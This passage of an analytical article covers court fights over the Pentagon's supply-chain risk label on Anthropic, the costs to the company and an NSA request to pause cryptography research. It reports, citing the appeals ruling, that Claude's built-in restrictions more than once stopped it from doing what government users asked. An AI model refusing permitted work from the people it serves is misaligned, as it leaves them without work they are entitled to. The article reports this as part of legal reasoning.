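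The government won some points. Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and found that several agencies had taken no final action. She also said that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during the US war with Iran. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges worried about unpredictable models. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

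On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, said the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term it considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. He also found that Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

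Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. She had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" in May and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company.

The rulings can both stand because they concern different measures.

| Measure | Effect | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Every agency had to stop using Claude | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
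| Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic | Military suppliers could not deal with the company at all | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under Section 4713 | Excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The laws also differ in wording. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product, so the Pentagon did not have to treat Anthropic as an adversary. And the D.C. Circuit was reviewing an exclusion from Pentagon systems, which is much easier to defend than an order to the whole government.

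This doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Both judges looked at the same few days in February and March, but Lin saw a punishment for speech and Katsas saw a contract dispute. I find Lin more persuasive on motive, because she could point to what Trump and Hegseth wrote before anyone had prepared a risk assessment. Katsas is more persuasive about the product, because Claude could still refuse a soldier's request even though Anthropic can't switch it off remotely. However, the Pentagon's tests before installing a model should catch many refusals.

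On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He based this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

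### A divided administration

While the Pentagon was telling judges that it could not trust Anthropic, other officials were asking the company for help. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and briefed several agencies on it before anyone outside the company could use it. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials on 17 April. Press reports cited in Lin's ruling describe the Office of Management and Budget preparing to let agencies use Mythos, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, starting to deploy it.

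The disagreement became public in September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios, "We trust Anthropic," and said the company had done what the government asked and was "back on the right side." The next day Michael posted on X that Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk at the Pentagon and for its contractors, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). Lin had struck down one designation a week earlier, so his statement was true only of the designation under Section 4713.

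The two men were probably thinking of different disputes. Lutnick's department had lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models after the company added safeguards, so from his point of view Anthropic had cooperated. But the company had not accepted the Pentagon's contract terms. Curi reports that Anthropic had also given co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in dealing with the White House because officials and Amodei did not get on. The company still kept its two prohibitions after this change.

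By October civilian agencies were buying from Anthropic again, and the company agreed to give federal agencies a new discount. A civil servant may now use Claude to draft a report on farm subsidies, for example, but a defence contractor may not use it on a contract to build a radar.

### What did refusal cost?

Losing the Pentagon contract was the smallest consequence of Anthropic's refusal. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. In mid-February 2026 the company said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so the contract would have added at most about 0.7%.

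The label could cost Anthropic far more than losing the award. The company told Lin's court that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. Even $2 billion would be ten times the award's ceiling. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the label meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

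These are Anthropic's own estimates, made while asking a court for an injunction, of what would happen without one. The statement reported by Reuters, that the designation has already cost the company billions, is stronger and harder to check. Lost sales do not appear in accounts, and a company growing this fast can lose many customers without shrinking.

Anthropic kept growing. Investors had valued it at $380 billion in February, and by early April it reported annualized revenue above $30 billion. The government's lawyers cited this growth as evidence that the designation had done no real harm. Lin gave the argument little weight because her injunction had blocked most of the measures since 26 March. That is fair, but the Section 4713 designation was in force throughout, so a lab can evidently survive exclusion from the Pentagon. This does not show whether Anthropic could have survived Hegseth's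 original ban.

Trade associations told the court that the government's actions had also harmed other companies, leading to terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and expensive work to remove Claude from products that contained it. The Pentagon lost access to a model that its secretary had praised, although it could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI. A smaller lab that couldn't afford months of litigation and relied more on defence sales would probably have had to accept the government's terms.

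### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had made a very different kind of demand, asking OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, passwords and military messages secret. The NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it had an interest in who learned of a weakness first.

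On 5 December the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government before the public, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

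The labs had much less reason to resist than Anthropic had in February. They did not want criminals to have these methods either, and nobody was asking them to permit a use they thought wrong. The agency reportedly made a request, with no public deadline or threat. Some outside experts still saw drawbacks to agreeing. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but argued against slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries.

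Anthropic was still suing the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, when it signed the joint statement. Neither company has said publicly whether it paused the research as the NSA had asked.
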